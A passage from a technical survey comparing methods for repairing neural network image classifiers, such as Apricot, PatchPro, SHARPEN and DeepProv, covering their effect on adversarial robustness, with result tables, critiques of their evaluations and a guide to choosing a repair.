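You et al. tested these methods on ordinary misclassifications and measured adversarial robustness only as a side effect of the repair. Their study shows how a repair may affect robustness, but it does not rank the methods by how well they fix errors on adversarial inputs.

HUDD had the worst side effect, raising attack success on every dataset, by between 4.1% and 8.7% in relative terms on the four smaller ones. It groups failures by heatmaps of the network's inner activity, picks similar images from the repair set and retrains on them. You et al. suspect overfitting to a small number of failures. HUDD selected ordinary images, so this result does not show that retraining on adversarial images would also raise attack success, but it is a good reason to attack a network again after any repair.

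The paper recommends Apricot and Editable Training to teams that care about robustness, but its tables only partly support this. Apricot reduced attack success by 69.87% on MNIST and 67.85% on CIFAR-10, but increased it by 6.80% on UTKFace and 1.09% on CIFAR10S. Editable Training was usable on only two of the five datasets, and it reduced attack success on both. On CIFAR-10, Apricot lowered attack success from about 65% to 20.9% without any adversarial training. A reduction that large calls for checks for gradient masking before anyone relies on it.

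Combining the old and repaired networks can reduce the damage. You et al. tried several ways of doing this, such as averaging the two networks' class probabilities. In their example, which applied Apricot to UTKFace, combining the networks reduced both negative flips and attack success while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, the product then has to run two networks for every picture, and the method reduces the side effects without removing their cause.

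### Repairs aimed at adversarial inputs

Chi and colleagues built PatchPro to repair a network's behavior throughout the region that the perturbation budget allows around an image. It trains a separate patch for each failing image and leaves the old weights unchanged. Bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far each wrong logit can exceed the correct one anywhere in that region. Training lowers these limits until all are negative, which proves that no permitted change alters the label. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the region in two and works on each half with tighter bounds.

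They compared it with other methods on adversarial inputs made with PGD. The results below are for a CNN on MNIST, with 200 inputs and an L∞ budget of 0.1.

| Method | Inputs repaired | Drop in accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE (weight search) | 0% | 2.8% | 8 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 2.2% | 41 |
| APRNN, a successor to PRDNN | 100% | 0.3% | 179 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0% | 1,801 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 91.5% | 0.4% | 18 |
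| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0% | 75 |

Guaranteed repair of the listed inputs can greatly reduce accuracy on others. At a budget of 0.3, PRDNN again repaired all 200 inputs, but accuracy fell by 36.8%. REASSURE avoided such losses but ran out of time or memory with 500 inputs. TRADES ran for only 18 seconds here, so we can infer little about full adversarial training from its results.

PatchPro's proof is stronger than a guarantee for individual inputs, but a lookup table could give the same guarantee without patches. PatchPro chooses a patch by checking whether the incoming image is within the perturbation budget of a stored image whose correct label it knows, and the table could return that label. The value of the patches therefore depends on how they perform on images outside the budget of every stored image.

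For those, PatchPro uses the patches trained for the class that the old network predicts on the unaltered picture, and applies the same patches to every altered version. A deployed classifier under attack receives only the altered picture, which the old network may already misclassify. A test that selects patches from the unaltered picture therefore gives the defence information that it would not have in use. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect altered pictures and recover the correct class. On large networks, PatchPro also no longer provides the proof, because it estimates the region in feature space from a sample of attacks.

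*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARPEN, a tool that repairs a network by editing its weights. SHARPEN estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong output, selects the most suspect ones and searches for better parameters without using gradients. On a CIFAR-10 network, editing the most suspect neurons reduced the success of stored FGSM inputs by 95.00%, while editing random ones reduced it by 0.48%.

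| Method | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | −95.00% | −0.66% | −99.80% | −0.37% |
| CARE | −90.10% | −2.05% | −96.20% | −2.04% |
| INNER | −72.20% | −0.11% | −99.50% | −10.19% |
| APRNN | −68.60% | −0.57% | −96.70% | −33.98% |
| PIAT (adversarial training) | −82.37% | 0.00% | −73.45% | −3.16% |

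These figures do not show that SHARPEN makes a network more robust than adversarial training does. Sun and colleagues generated the adversarial inputs with FGSM, kept the successful ones and divided them into a repair set and a test set. They do not report testing the repaired networks against new attacks, which adversarial training is designed to resist.

Sun and colleagues also measure the repair's success leniently. The attacks aimed at one target class, "airplane" for CIFAR-10 and a 20 km/h speed limit for the traffic signs, and an attack counts as successful only if the network gives that label. If the repair changes the label of an altered ship from "airplane" to "bird", the attack counts as defeated although the answer is still wrong. A team that tries SHARPEN should report accuracy on the altered images and attack the repaired network again with PGD or AutoAttack.

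*DeepProv* (2025) analyses a graph of the computations behind each prediction and uses it to adjust individual neurons. It reports that accuracy on adversarial inputs rose by about 55% on average, in tests that included an MNIST network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The repairs worked best against the attack they were made for and helped only partly against others. *DeepProv* also adds a detector so that the adjustments apply only to inputs that look adversarial. As with any added detector, a convincing test would need an adaptive attack on the detector and the repaired network together.

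### Choosing a repair

Adversarial training from the existing weights is the sensible default when a requirement covers a whole perturbation budget on new images and the team has the data. Editing and patching suit smaller jobs, such as correcting a few known errors while the team prepares a retrained version. With any of these methods, the guarantee in the table does not replace running new attacks and counting negative flips.

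| Situation | Method | Guarantee | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images must withstand a stated budget, and training data are available | Adversarial training from the existing weights | None | Lower clean accuracy and negative flips |
| Many ordinary errors, with extra labelled images | Light fine-tuning, such as FSGMix or DeepRepair | None | Small gains, and possibly lower robustness |
| No original training data, but some labelled failures and correct images | Weight search, such as Arachne | None | Very few repairs on a large network |
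| A short list of images must get the right label | Provable repair of the final layer | Correct labels on the listed images, if a solution exists | Damage to images not on the list |
| Outputs away from a failure must stay exactly as they are | REASSURE patch | Correct label in one linear region, no change beyond its edge | Adversarial inputs in neighbouring regions |
| Known images must withstand every change within the budget | PatchPro on a small network | Proof for each stored image, if training succeeds | No proven protection for new images |
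| No correct answer may be lost | NeuRecover with a heavy penalty on flips, or the old network with doubtful cases sent to a person | None for NeuRecover on new images; unchanged network outputs if the old network stays | Almost no errors repaired |
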